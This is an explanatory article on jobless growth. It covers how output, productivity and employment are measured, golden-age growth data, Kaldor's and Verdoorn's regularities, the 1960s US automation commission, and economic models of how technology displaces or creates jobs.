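# Jobless growth: have output and productivity stopped bringing jobs since the post-war golden age?

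## What is jobless growth, and how is it measured?

Jobless growth occurs when an economy's output grows for several years while employment stays flat or falls. For about 25 years after the Second World War, the rich countries combined fast growth in output and productivity with low unemployment. Many economists hold that the link between growth and jobs weakened after about 1980, and some of them blame information technology. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which statistics they compare. "Growth" can mean growth in output or in output per hour, and "jobs" can mean the number of people employed, the share of the population employed or a low unemployment rate.

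The term also has a looser use. The United Nations Development Programme's *Human Development Report 1993* announced a "new and disturbing phenomenon: jobless growth". It cited France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which lost jobs between 1973 and 1987 while their output rose and so fit the strict definition. It also cited developing countries, where employment had grown only about half as fast as output. Those countries were adding jobs, and each worker was producing more, as one would expect in a poor country that is getting richer. The strict definition is more useful, because almost every growing economy would qualify if the term covered any case where employment grows more slowly than output.

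### The basic measures

Output is the quantity of goods and services an economy produces. Statisticians add up its value in money and remove the effect of price changes. The total for a whole country is gross domestic product, or GDP. Employment is the number of people with work, and hours are the total time they work.

In the United States, the counts of employed and unemployed people come from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* sets out the rules. People aged 16 or over count as employed if, in the survey week, they did any work for pay or profit, even a few hours, or at least 15 hours of unpaid work in a family business. They count as unemployed if they have no job, are available for work and have actively looked for it in the previous four weeks, though workers waiting for recall from a layoff need not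 have looked. Employed and unemployed people together make up the labour force, which excludes most students, retired people and stay-at-home parents, as well as anyone who has given up looking for work.

Three ratios follow, and they have different denominators:

- The participation rate is the labour force as a share of the population aged 16 and over.
- The employment rate is the number of employed people as a share of that same population.
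- The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people as a share of the labour force.

When an unemployed person stops looking for work, the unemployment and participation rates fall, but the employment rate does not change. Names and age limits vary by source. The Illinois Department of Employment Security's *Glossary of Labor Force Terms Used in the Current Population Survey* uses the term "employment-participation rate" for the employment rate, and many international sources only count people up to age 64. The population used to calculate the American rate has no upper age limit, so a wave of retirements lowers the employment rate even if every younger worker keeps their job.

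The job count reported in the news each month comes from a separate survey of employers. The two surveys produce different counts by design, as the Chicago Fed's *Reading the Labor Market When Population Is a Moving Target* (2026) explains. (The Chicago Fed is a regional bank of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.) The household survey includes many self-employed people the employer survey leaves out, and it counts a person with two jobs once.

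Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. Some sources divide by the number of workers instead, which gives a different result whenever the average working week changes. The main American series covers nonfarm business, which, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of methods, excludes farms, general government, nonprofit institutions, household staff and the rental value of owner-occupied homes. A hiring drive in public schools would raise national employment but leave the hours in this series unchanged.

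### The growth identity

Since labour productivity is output divided by hours, output must equal hours multiplied by labour productivity. In growth rates the multiplication becomes, very nearly, a sum:

growth of output = growth of hours + growth of output per hour

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that US nonfarm business output grew 2.7 percent a year over the business cycle that began in the fourth quarter of 2019, measured through the third quarter of 2026. Hours grew 0.4 percent a year and output per hour 2.3 percent, so in the accounting sense higher productivity accounted for about 85 percent of the growth. Productivity grew faster than in the previous cycle, from 2007 to 2019, when it rose 1.5 percent a year, but close to its average of 2.2 percent since 1947. The slow growth of hours is more unusual. Shawn Sprague, an economist at the Bureau,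 noted in *What can labor productivity tell us about the U.S. economy?* (2014) that hours in the business sector had not quite doubled since 1947, which is growth of roughly 1 percent a year.

The sum is an approximation that becomes less accurate over long periods. In one illustration, Sprague subtracts 10 percent growth in hours from 42 percent growth in output to get a productivity gain of 32 percent. Dividing 1.42 by 1.10 gives the correct gain, 29 percent. At annual rates of 2 or 3 percent, the error is too small to matter.

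Total hours worked are the number of workers multiplied by the average hours each works, so employers can cut them by laying people off or by shortening the week. In Sprague's figures for the American recession of 2007 to 2009 and its aftermath, total hours at the end of 2009 were about 10 percent lower than three years earlier. Most of the fall came from lost jobs, as employment was down 8 percent and the average week about 2 percent.

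The same arithmetic applies to the UNDP's table of growth rates, with workers in place of hours. Between 1973 and 1987, German output grew 1.8 percent a year while employment shrank 0.9 percent, so output per worker grew about 2.7 percent. American output grew only slightly faster, at 2.2 percent, but employment grew 1.9 percent, so output per worker grew 0.3 percent.

Output, hours and output per hour are linked by definition, so their growth rates alone cannot show whether productivity gains cost Germany its jobs or have held back American hiring since 2019. If American output per hour had risen by only 1.3 percent a year since then, hours would have risen by 1.4 percent a year only if output had still grown by 2.7 percent. Slower productivity growth might have meant higher prices, lower incomes and fewer sales, in which case hours might not have grown any faster. Causation can also run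 the other way, because employers who cannot find workers have a reason to buy machines, which raises productivity. The Bureau's *Technical note* to its productivity figures warns that they do not isolate the contribution of labour, capital or anything else. It lists technology, investment, the level of output and the use of capacity among the many influences that jointly affect them.

Productivity figures can mislead on their own, as they did in 2009. Sprague reports that output per hour rose 5.6 percent between the end of 2008 and the end of 2009, the fastest four-quarter gain in more than 35 years. Productivity jumped because employers cut hours by about 6 percent while output fell only slightly. Unemployment approached 10 percent. Over the next four years, hours recovered, the economy improved, and productivity growth dropped to 1.1 percent a year.

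Sprague reports that American businesses produced 42 percent more in 2013 than in 1998 with the same total hours, about 194 billion, although the population had grown by more than 40 million. But 1998 was a boom year, and at the end of 2013 hours were still about 3 percent below their level of late 2007, so the slump explains some of the lack of growth in hours. We cannot tell how much of it was a lasting change by comparing only two dates.

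### How jobs can stall without a rise in unemployment

Suppose a country has a labour force of 10,000 people. Of these, 9,500 have jobs and 500 are looking for one, so the unemployment rate is 5 percent. Output per worker rises 2 percent a year. Here are three versions of the following year:

| What happens | Labour force | Jobs | Unemployed | Unemployment rate | Output growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
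| Labour force grows 1 percent, employers add 95 jobs | 10,100 | 9,595 | 505 | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| Labour force grows 1 percent, employers add no jobs | 10,100 | 9,500 | 600 | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| Labour force does not grow, employers add no jobs | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 5.0% | 2.0% |

The two versions without new jobs have the same output, productivity and employment, and both are jobless growth by the strict definition. But unemployment rises by 100 people in the version where the labour force grows, while it stays the same if the labour force does not grow.

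The 95 jobs in the top row are the country's break-even job growth, the number of new jobs that keeps the unemployment rate steady. The Chicago Fed's economists calculate the American figure by multiplying the working-age population, the trend participation rate and the share of the labour force that would have work in normal times. They then adjust for the gap between the two surveys and take the month-to-month change. The result depends on the population estimate, and during the immigration surge of 2022 to 2024, rival estimates moved the break-even number by as much as 66,000 jobs a month.

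The break-even number has fallen a long way. Mary Daly, president of the San Francisco Fed, notes in *Monetary Policy in a Slow (to No) Growth Labor Market* (2026) that the labour force often grew by more than 2 percent a year in the 1970s, as the baby boomers and large numbers of women entered it, and that its growth is now close to zero. Cheremukhin, Wilson and Zhou, in *Break-even employment declines as unauthorized immigration outflows continue*, put break-even growth at about 250,000 jobs a month in 2023 and near zero by late 2025. Daly advises judging the labour market by ratios, such as the employment rate and the unemployment rate, rather than by the count of new jobs.

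American states are a real counterpart to the invented country. *Population Growth and Labor Market Fragility* (De Soyres, Fleck and colleagues, 2026) sorted the states by their population growth before the national recessions that began between 1980 and 2007. The slowest-growing fifth lost jobs in about 40 percent of months, nearly twice the share in the fastest-growing fifth, but unemployment followed much the same path in both groups before and during the recessions. States are an imperfect parallel for a whole country, because people can leave a state where work is scarce, which keeps its unemployment rate down. The paper also compared recessions across rich countries, where moving away is harder, and again found no sign that slow population growth made unemployment rise more.

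### Jobless recoveries, the great decoupling and structural unemployment

A jobless recovery is shorter than jobless growth. Output starts to rise after a recession, but employment keeps falling or stays flat for many months before it rises too. After the 2001 recession, for example, private employment outside farming fell by a further 1.3 million before it began a sustained rise in September 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The "Jobless Recovery" From the 2001 Recession*. The economist Nick Perna usually gets credit for coining the phrase in the early 1990s, and the Chicago Fed's *Comparing Jobless Recoveries* (2010) also dates it to the aftermath of the 1990–91 recession. Perna may have only revived it, since a news column that Parwaz Radio reposted traces it back to at least 1938. The UNDP blurred the two ideas from the start by listing the American "jobless recovery"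 of the early 1990s as an example of jobless growth. Fortune (2026) used a newer label, "jobless expansion", in connection with a stagnating labour force.

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, then researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the name "great decoupling" to the gap that opened in the United States between productivity and both employment and typical incomes. Decoupling can happen without jobless growth. If productivity grows 2.5 percent a year and employment 1 percent, the gap widens while the economy adds jobs every year.

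Economists distinguish three kinds of unemployment, which need different remedies. Cyclical unemployment appears when spending in the economy falls short and firms sell less and employ fewer people. The jobs return when demand does. Structural unemployment remains when demand is normal, because workers' skills, locations or wages do not fit the jobs on offer. Frictional unemployment covers people who are between jobs. Economists call the structural and frictional parts together the natural rate. Surveys cannot measure it directly, because a worker who lost a job when an aircraft plant closed and is now applying elsewhere is counted as unemployed whether the cause is a slump or an obsolete skill. Economists have to estimate the division with models, so they can disagree about whether persistent unemployment comes from a shortage of demand or a lasting effect of technology.

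### Three relationships that the debate mixes

The relationship between output and employment describes how many jobs come with each additional percent of growth. A policy note from the Levy Institute (2013), an American economics research centre, calls this the Kaldor–Verdoorn effect, after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and Johannes Verdoorn. The relationship between productivity and employment describes whether faster gains in output per hour go with more jobs or fewer. Okun's law describes the relationship between growth and unemployment, which has tended to fall when output grows faster than its trend.

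Evidence about one of these is often poor evidence about another. In the invented country, trend output growth falls from 3 percent to 2 percent when the labour force stops growing. Output then grows at its new trend rate and unemployment does not change, as Okun's law would predict, even though growth has stopped bringing jobs. If discouraged workers stop looking for work, unemployment falls while output grows, which looks healthy even though nobody has been hired. For this reason the Levy Institute recommends reading the unemployment rate alongside the total number of people employed.

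Comparing employment with output can also give a different picture from comparing it with productivity. In the UNDP's table, American output growth slowed from 3.7 percent a year in 1960–73 to 2.2 percent in 1973–87, while employment growth edged up from 1.8 to 1.9 percent. Each percent of output growth came with about half a percent more jobs in the earlier period and nearly 0.9 percent in the later one. The link between output and jobs looked stronger because growth in output per worker had fallen from about 1.9 percent a year to 0.3. The new jobs did not guarantee low unemployment, since the labour force grew even faster for much of the 1970s.

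## How did growth, productivity and jobs move together from 1950 to 1973?

Economic historians call the years from about 1950 to 1973 the golden age because rich countries grew faster then than in any other long period on record. The standard figures come from Angus Maddison's *The World Economy*, published by the OECD. In Western Europe, Japan, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand taken together, output per head rose 3.7 percent a year from 1950 to 1973, compared with 2.0 percent from 1973 to 1998 and 1.6 percent from 1870 to 1913.

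The growth rates below are in percent a year, calculated from Maddison's totals. The unemployment rates are averages, and the later rows give separate averages for 1974–83, 1984–93 and 1994–98.

| | Output | Output per hour | Hours worked | Employment | Unemployment rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 1950–73 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| United States, 1973–98 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 7.4, 6.7, 5.3 |
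| Western Europe, 1950–73 | 4.7 | 4.8 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| Western Europe, 1973–98 | 2.0 | 2.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 6.0, 9.2, 10.7 |
| Japan, 1950–73 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Japan, 1973–98 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.1, 2.3, 3.4 |

Western Europe means 12 countries in the growth columns and a slightly different set of 11 in the unemployment column.

Growth per head has kept slowing since. In *Jobless Growth and the New Great Transformation*, Compagnucci, Gallegati and colleagues estimate that it averaged 3 percent a year in the OECD countries in the 1960s, 2.5 percent in the 1970s, 2.1 percent in the 1980s, 1.8 percent in the 1990s and 1.2 percent from 2000 to 2019. Their figure for the 1960s is below Maddison's 3.7 percent, perhaps partly because the two cover different sets of countries.

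### Did golden-age growth create many jobs?

Growth created rather few jobs in Western Europe between 1950 and 1973. Employment grew about as fast as the population, so 43.4 percent of all Western Europeans, children included, had a job in 1950 and 43.3 percent had one in 1973. Total hours worked fell by 3 percent while output nearly tripled, so higher output per hour accounted for all of the growth and a little more.

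Employment could rise while total hours fell because the average working year shrank by a sixth, from about 2,080 hours to 1,730. In 1973, 130 million Western Europeans had jobs. If the average working year had stayed at its 1950 length, the same total hours would have filled only 108 million jobs. This calculation ignores the effects of longer hours on wages, output and much else, but it suggests that shorter hours mattered a lot for the number of jobs.

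Austria and Ireland even meet the strict definition of jobless growth. Austrian output more than tripled between 1950 and 1973, while employment slipped from 3.22 million to 3.16 million. Irish output doubled and employment fell by an eighth. Revenga and Bentolila's *What affects the employment rate intensity of growth?* estimates how strongly the employment rate responds to output growth in 11 OECD countries over roughly the 30 years to the mid-1990s. Its estimates are lowest for Japan and Austria, and highest for the United States, Canada and Britain.

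So low unemployment in Western Europe mostly reflected a labour force that was already employed and grew slowly. Employers in some countries ran short of workers. Between 1950 and 1973, Germany gained 7.1 million people through net migration and France gained 3.6 million. Italy lost 2.1 million, yet its unemployment still averaged 5.5 percent, higher than in the United States. French unemployment averaged 2.0 percent, even though the share of the population in work fell from 47 to 41 percent.

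Japan fits this account only in part. Productivity grew very fast and accounted for more than four fifths of economic growth, but employment also grew 1.7 percent a year, slightly faster than in the United States, and the share of the population in work rose from 43 to 48 percent. Japan also had hardly any unemployment. The United States added jobs almost as quickly but had the highest unemployment of the three, because its labour force was growing quickly too.

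Much of the productivity growth in Europe and Japan came from catching up with the United States. Output per hour in Western Europe rose from 44 percent of the American level in 1950 to 68 percent in 1973, and in Japan it rose from 16 to 49 percent. Crafts and Toniolo, in *Post-war Growth*, put catch-up at the centre of the period, though they do not think it happened automatically. Workers were also leaving farms for industry and services, and the economist Jonathan Temple has used growth accounting to measure how much this shift added to productivity. A farmhand who takes a factory job usually produces more, which raises output and output per hour, but the number of people employed does not change.

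Because a country can catch up only once, growth was likely to slow after 1973 whatever happened to the labour market. This makes Western Europe in the golden age a poor benchmark for the claim that growth used to bring plenty of jobs. American employment grew a little faster after 1973 than before. The clearest deterioration is in European unemployment, which had quadrupled by the mid-1990s. Maddison blames this mainly on governments that gave up full employment as their chief aim and turned to fighting inflation.

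### Kaldor's stylised facts

In 1961, halfway through the golden age, Nicholas Kaldor drew up a list of "stylised facts", meaning broad regularities that a theory of growth ought to explain. There were six:

1. Output per worker keeps growing.
2. Capital per worker keeps growing too.
3. The real return on capital stays roughly constant.
4. The ratio of capital to output stays roughly constant.
5. Labour and capital each receive a roughly constant share of national income.
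6. Growth rates differ a good deal between countries, even among the fast growers.

The fifth matters most for the argument about technology and work. The labour share is the total wage bill divided by output. The wage bill is hours times the hourly wage, and output is hours times output per hour, so the hours cancel:

labour share = hourly wage / output per hour

Labour's share of income can stay constant only if wages grow as fast as productivity. Autor and Salomons (2017) recall in *Does Productivity Growth Threaten Employment?* that John Maynard Keynes called this constancy "a bit of a miracle". They add that this stability gave economists, though not the general public, grounds to believe that machines need not make labour irrelevant.

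None of Kaldor's facts concerns the number of people in work, however. Labour's share of income can stay constant while the workforce shrinks, if pay per worker rises enough. The facts are evidence that workers shared in productivity gains, but they are weak evidence about jobs.

### Verdoorn's relationship and the direction of cause

Kaldor's other contribution bears on jobs directly. In an inaugural lecture at Cambridge in 1966, he compared industrialised countries over the decade from 1953–54 to 1963–64 and found that those with faster growth in manufacturing output also had faster growth in labour productivity. He named the pattern Verdoorn's law, as the historian of economics Mauro Boianovsky recounts, after Johannes Verdoorn, who had estimated it earlier. McCombie (2013) gives it in round numbers, where all the growth rates are for manufacturing and in percent a year:

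productivity growth = 1.0 + 0.5 × output growth

employment growth = −1.0 + 0.5 × output growth

If output grows 2 percent, productivity also grows 2 percent and employment does not change. Each extra point of output growth adds half a point to productivity growth and half a point to employment growth, so if output grows 6 percent, productivity grows 4 percent and employment 2 percent. If output grows less than 2 percent, manufacturing employment falls.

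McCombie prefers the employment equation because the productivity equation has output on both sides, so an error that inflates a country's output would also inflate its productivity. If both equations are fitted to the same data by ordinary regression, the slope of one determines the slope of the other, but the employment equation does not make the fit look closer than it is.

Kaldor held that output growth causes productivity growth. A bigger market lets firms specialise, run longer production lines and use larger machines, so each worker produces more. But output and productivity would also grow together if the cause ran the other way, with better machines lowering prices and lower prices raising sales. Catch-up could produce the same pattern, because a country that quickly copies foreign methods gets fast growth in both.

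The direction of causation matters because the theories predict different effects on jobs. In Kaldor's account, if governments cut spending and manufacturing output growth drops from 6 percent to 2 percent, productivity growth and employment growth each fall by two points. An economist who compared the two might conclude that productivity creates jobs, when weak demand had slowed both. If instead a new machine raises productivity in an industry whose customers already buy all they want, jobs disappear. A correlation between productivity and employment mixes cases like these, and its sign depends on which is more common in the data.

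Economists have not settled whether Kaldor's mechanism explains the coefficient. Budhiraja (2022) shows that a coefficient between 0 and 1 can arise without economies of scale or growth-induced technical change, so it does not prove the mechanism. Crafts (2018), in *The Golden Age of European Economic Growth*, expects mainstream growth economists to reject the mechanism. Crafts also notes that Maddison credited economies of scale with only a small part of golden-age growth, and calls that estimate "no more than a guess".

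### The American automation scare

In the early 1960s, many Americans thought that productivity was growing too fast. Unemployment was about 3 percent when the Korean War ended in 1953, but after each recession that followed it stopped falling at a higher level, and in 1960 it was 5.6 percent. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours worked outside farming grew only 0.4 percent a year in each of the two business cycles between 1953 and 1960, down from 2.0 percent in the cycle before. Meanwhile, computers had begun to run assembly lines and do office work. The historian Andrew Meade McGee describes a growing "automation panic" in the press and among the public in *Confronting Automation*. People feared that output per worker would rise faster than demand, and some expected machines to take over all but a few jobs.

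A Senate subcommittee took up the question in July 1964 (U.S. Senate, *Nation's Manpower Revolution*, 1964). In August, President Lyndon Johnson signed a law creating the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress. Unemployment had already fallen to about 5 percent, and it was 3.8 percent when the commission published *Technology and the American Economy* in February 1966 (Timothy Taylor, *Conversable Economist* blog, 2014). The 14 members included Walter Reuther, head of the car workers' union, and Thomas Watson Jr., head of IBM. Only two were economists, according to *The New York Review of Books*. One was Robert Solow, who had written in 1965 that it might be impossible even in principle to tell whether automation creates or destroys more jobs.

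The commission worked from the growth identity, under which unemployment falls only if output grows faster than productivity and the labour force combined, after allowing for shorter hours. Output per hour in the private economy had grown 3.2 percent a year since 1947, compared with 2 percent in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War, and labour force growth had risen from about 1 percent a year to 1.5 percent after 1953. But output growth had fallen from 5.2 percent a year in 1947–53 to 2.4 percent in 1953–60. The commission calculated that another 0.4 points of growth a year would have stopped unemployment from rising. Over the seven years, that adds up to 2.8 points, close to the actual 2.7-point rise in unemployment.

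The calculation assumed that faster output growth would not have raised productivity growth. If Verdoorn's relationship held for the whole economy, half of any extra growth would have come from higher productivity, and the country would have needed about 0.8 points more growth. That is still modest, so the commission's conclusion holds. It blamed the unemployment on demand that had grown too slowly, and called it "the consequence of passive public policy".

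The 1960s provide good evidence that technology had not caused the high US unemployment of the late 1950s. The government cut taxes in 1964, output grew about 4.5 percent a year between 1960 and 1965, and unemployment fell to 4 percent while productivity kept rising. Young, less educated and Black workers and factory workers gained more than their share of the new jobs. Extra spending should have done little for the least skilled if the unemployed had lacked the skills for an automated economy. The period is weaker evidence about the future, because military spending on Vietnam was also rising. Productivity also grew only about 3 percent a year, so the period doesn't show what would happen to jobs if it grew much faster.

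The commission did accept that particular people lost their jobs to technology, and wrote that it "eliminates jobs, not work". Employment in coal mining fell 46 percent between 1947 and 1954. The number of farmers and farm workers dropped from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. Yet total employment grew 22 percent between 1947 and 1965, while output per hour in the private economy rose 81 percent.

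Its proposals started with demand. It urged the government to bring unemployment down to 3.5 percent or less by the beginning of 1967, through tax cuts and public spending. For people who would still be unable to find work, it wanted the government to act as employer of last resort, with an initial $2 billion for about 500,000 public service jobs. It also proposed:

- a minimum income for every family
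- 14 years of free public education
- a national computer system to match workers with vacancies
- permanent help for families who moved away from declining areas

It rejected any attempt to slow productivity growth, on the grounds that this would hold down wages and living standards.

Reuther and two other union leaders signed the report but complained that it lacked urgency, and they wanted national economic planning. Philip Sporn, from the electricity industry, thought it gave technology too little credit.

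The commission expected output per hour in the whole economy to keep growing about 2.8 percent a year, and the labour force almost 2 percent. At those rates, output would have to grow more than 4 percent a year just to keep unemployment steady. By Maddison's figures, American productivity growth fell by nearly half after 1973, but unemployment still rose, to an average of 7.4 percent between 1974 and 1983.

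## How can rising productivity add jobs or remove them?

A productivity gain cuts the labour needed for each unit of output, but it also cuts the cost, and people buy more when goods are cheaper. Faster productivity growth therefore need not destroy jobs, and slower growth did not keep American unemployment down after 1973. Economists disagree mainly about how much more people buy, how soon, and whether making the extra goods still takes human labour.

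### One industry

Consider a cloth industry in which labour is the only cost and competition keeps the price equal to cost. If each worker produces A yards an hour and earns an hourly wage w, a yard costs w / A. When A rises and the wage does not, the price falls in step. The effect on sales depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage rise in sales that follows a 1 percent cut in price. If e is constant, sales grow in proportion to A^e. Employment is sales divided by output per worker, so:

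employment = constant × A^(e − 1)

Suppose productivity rises 10 percent. The price then falls 9.1 percent, and the number of jobs depends on e:

| Elasticity e | Sales | Employment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | +4.9% | −4.7% |
| 1 | +10% | no change |
| 2 | +21% | +10% |

The speed of productivity growth affects how fast employment changes but not the direction. With an elasticity of 2, faster progress creates jobs faster.

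The formula also assumes that competition makes firms pass on productivity gains in full as lower prices. If they pass on only half of each gain (in proportional terms), the exponent becomes e/2 − 1, and the elasticity must exceed 2 for the industry to add jobs.

Bessen (2018), in *AI and Jobs*, uses this formula to explain why American cotton textiles, steel and cars first added jobs and later lost them. Output per hour in cotton textiles rose nearly 30-fold during the 19th century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose 100-fold, so the mills needed many more workers. Productivity kept rising in the 20th century, but employment fell. Between 1958 and 2011, the number of production workers fell from over 300,000 to 16,000 in woven cotton and synthetic cloth, and from over 500,000 to 100,000 in steel.

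Bessen's explanation is that demand became saturated. At a high price, people buy cloth only for the uses they value most, such as a first set of clothes. As the price falls, they buy a second set, then curtains, and sales rise faster than the price drops. Eventually most people have all the cloth they want, and further price cuts add few sales. Bessen estimates that the elasticity for cotton fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. For steel it fell from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. By the formula, jobs per head start to shrink once the elasticity drops below 1, though population growth can keep total jobs rising for longer.

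Two older explanations can account for an industry losing jobs, but not for its earlier growth. One is that jobs leave the industries where productivity grows fastest. But in the 19th century productivity grew faster in textiles than in grain farming, and workers still moved from farms to mills. The other is that people spend a smaller share of their income on necessities as they get richer. That fits the decline of textiles, but not the century in which cloth sales soared.

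Bessen's curves fit the history closely with labour productivity as the only explanatory variable, but a flexible curve can usually link two series that both rise for a century or more, as productivity and consumption did. The longer paper, *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen 2017), provides a better test. If demand is satisfied for manufactured goods but not for services, computers should eliminate more jobs in manufacturing than elsewhere. Between 1984 and 2007, computer use was associated with job losses of about 3 percent a year in manufacturing and gains of about 1 percent a year in other industries. When Bessen allowed for fixed differences between industries, the gap between manufacturing and other industries remained, but the gain outside manufacturing disappeared.

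Trade can also remove jobs. Bessen estimates that technology accounts for 71 percent of the textile jobs lost between 1950 and 2011, but only 35 percent of those lost after 1995, when imported clothing took much of the market.

### Ricardo's change of mind

Job losses in one industry need not mean fewer jobs across the whole country. Landmann (2002), in *Employment, Productivity and Output Growth*, calls assuming otherwise a fallacy of composition and gives farming as the standard example. Agriculture employed 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs about 2 percent now, according to Felipe, Bajaro and colleagues (2020), in *What do tests of the relationship between employment growth and technical progress hide?* Cheaper food left households with more money for other things, and other industries hired. Landmann also rejects the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to share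 out, known as the "lump of labour" fallacy.

The English economist David Ricardo at first took a similar view. If stocking-makers became four times as productive and sales only doubled, half of them would lose their jobs, but the owners of the capital that had employed them would hire them to make something else. Cotton spinning seemed to support this. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 hours around 1795. Weavers still worked by hand at home, and cheap yarn gave them so much business that many former spinners joined them. Then factories began to install power looms, and the real wages of handloom weavers more than halved between 1806 and 1820.

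Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' protests probably changed Ricardo's mind, though they have no direct proof. In a new chapter for the 1821 edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo showed that a machine can be profitable for its owner and still hurt workers. In his example, a capitalist with £20,000 spends £13,000 of it on wages each year, and the workers produce goods worth £15,000, for a profit of £2,000. One year, half of the workers build a machine instead, and the year ends with a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500. After the capitalist spends the usual £2,000 of profit, only £5,500 is left for wages. Total capital and profit are the same as before, but wages have fallen by more than half.

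Ricardo expected the harm to fade because cheaper goods would let capitalists save more and use the savings to hire people. In *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages*, Nassau Senior (1830) accepted Ricardo's example as one of only two cases in which machinery could lower wages generally. The other was a machine that uses up more of the goods workers consume than it produces. Ricardo's example relies on wages being paid out of a stock of goods made the year before. A modern firm can borrow to pay for a machine, so it doesn't have to cut its wage bill first.

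### Compensation mechanisms and how they fail

Karl Marx gave the name "compensation theory" to the claim that markets create new work for people displaced by machines. Vivarelli (2012), in *Innovation, Employment and Skills in Advanced and Developing Countries*, breaks the theory into six mechanisms.

Economists have largely dropped the simplest argument that rising productivity adds jobs, which is that workers find jobs building the machines. Marx objected that a machine is profitable only if making it takes fewer workers than it replaces. Machine-makers also use labour-saving methods, and many new machines replace worn-out ones.

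**Lower prices** can create jobs by raising sales, in the affected industry or in others. This fails if firms face little competition and keep the savings. It can also fail because dismissed workers stop spending, as Thomas Malthus and John Stuart Mill pointed out. Suppose 100 bakers earn £1 each and bake 100 loaves, which sell for £1 each. New ovens let 90 bakers make the same 100 loaves, and the price drops to 90p. The 90 who keep their jobs earn £90, which buys exactly 100 loaves, so the bakeries have no reason to rehire the other ten. If they did, the 100 bakers would earn £100, enough to buy the 111 loaves they could now bake.

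This tiny economy can settle at either 90 or 100 jobs. Moving from 90 to 100 takes extra spending, for example from a tax cut or cheaper credit. The American automation commission in effect recommended this in 1966. The example also suggests why hours worked might fall for a while after technology improves, as some economists find in American data.

**Higher incomes.** Workers who keep their jobs may get part of the productivity gain as higher pay, and their spending can create jobs. Vivarelli argues that this worked well in the 1950s and 1960s, when unions could bargain for part of each gain, but has weakened since. Felipe and colleagues describe how rising productivity can instead reduce spending. If there is already unemployment, wages are slow to follow productivity, so total pay falls as jobs disappear. Consumers then spend less, and firms may invest less.

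**New investment.** Before competition brings prices down, the innovating firm earns extra profit, which it can invest in ways that create jobs, as Ricardo hoped. That hope fails if firms are too pessimistic to invest, as John Maynard Keynes feared, or if they spend the profit on more labour-saving equipment.

**Lower wages.** Unemployment pushes wages down until firms find it worth hiring again. But lower wages also reduce spending, so firms may expect fewer sales and hire less. Firms also do not readily return to older, more labour-intensive methods when labour gets a little cheaper. Even when the mechanism works, people get their jobs back at lower pay. Falling wages also weaken the higher-income mechanism, which depends on rising wages.

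**New products.** Vivarelli considers new products the most powerful mechanism, and even Marx accepted that machinery opens up new kinds of work. The number of jobs varies widely by product, and cars created far more than home computers did. A new product can take sales from an old one, so the net gain may be small.

An earlier survey by Vivarelli (2007), *Innovation and Employment*, concludes that compensation always operates to some extent, but that we can't assume in advance it will be complete. Keynes, who popularised the term "technological unemployment" in 1930, thought the problem was temporary. He defined it as unemployment that arises when we find ways to save labour faster than we find new uses for it.

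The historical record supports Keynes over the long run. Landmann notes that employment in rich countries has easily kept up with a growing labour force since the Industrial Revolution, and that people have taken part of the productivity gain as leisure. But by many estimates that Acemoglu and Johnson cite, British wages took more than a working lifetime to catch up with productivity in the Industrial Revolution.

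### Machines that take over tasks

Bessen's formula describes technology that makes workers more productive at their existing work. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, study what happens when machines take some of the work away. They treat production as a set of tasks, some for workers and some for machines, and track three effects:

- Displacement: machines take over tasks that people used to do, so labour gets a smaller share of output.
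- Productivity: cheaper production raises output, which raises demand for labour in the tasks people still do.
- Reinstatement: new tasks appear in which people do better than machines.

Suppose an economy produces £1,000 of output from 100 tasks, and each task receives an equal share of the proceeds. People do 60 of the tasks, so they earn £600. Machines then take over six, which leaves people with 54. If output does not change, the wage bill falls to £540. If automation raises output by 5 percent, the wage bill is £567, still below £600. Output would have to grow by about 11 percent for the wage bill to recover fully. But if output rises 5 percent and six new tasks for people also replace six that machines used to do, people are back to 60 tasks and earn £630.

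The machines that harm workers most are those only slightly cheaper than the people they replace. They displace as many workers as a far more productive machine would, but add little output that could create work elsewhere.

Output per hour rises in all these cases. It would also rise if technology made each worker better at the same tasks, so productivity statistics cannot show which is happening. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that firms hire according to how much one more worker would add, not average output per worker. In a nearly automatic factory, average output per worker can be enormous even though one more worker would add almost nothing.

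Acemoglu and Johnson say that new tasks became common in Britain only after about 1850, decades after the power loom was introduced. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that part of the slowdown in American employment growth came from faster displacement of workers from existing tasks and weaker reinstatement of workers in new ones. The theory does not explain why displacement and reinstatement should balance, so their net effect has to be estimated from data.

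### Faster growth and the life of a job

Even if new jobs fully replace old ones, unemployment can rise because people need time to move between them. Search models of unemployment, which the economist Christopher Pissarides helped to develop, take account of this. A firm pays the cost of hiring at the start and earns the return over the life of the job. If profits from the job grow along with the economy, the job's value is roughly:

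value of a job = first-year profit / (r + s − g)

Here r is the interest rate, s is the yearly chance that the job ends, and g is the growth rate. Suppose the profit is £1,000, r is 5 percent and s is 10 percent. If growth rises from 2 to 3 percent, the job's value rises from about £7,700 to £8,300. Firms then have more reason to hire, and unemployment falls. Economists call this the capitalisation effect.

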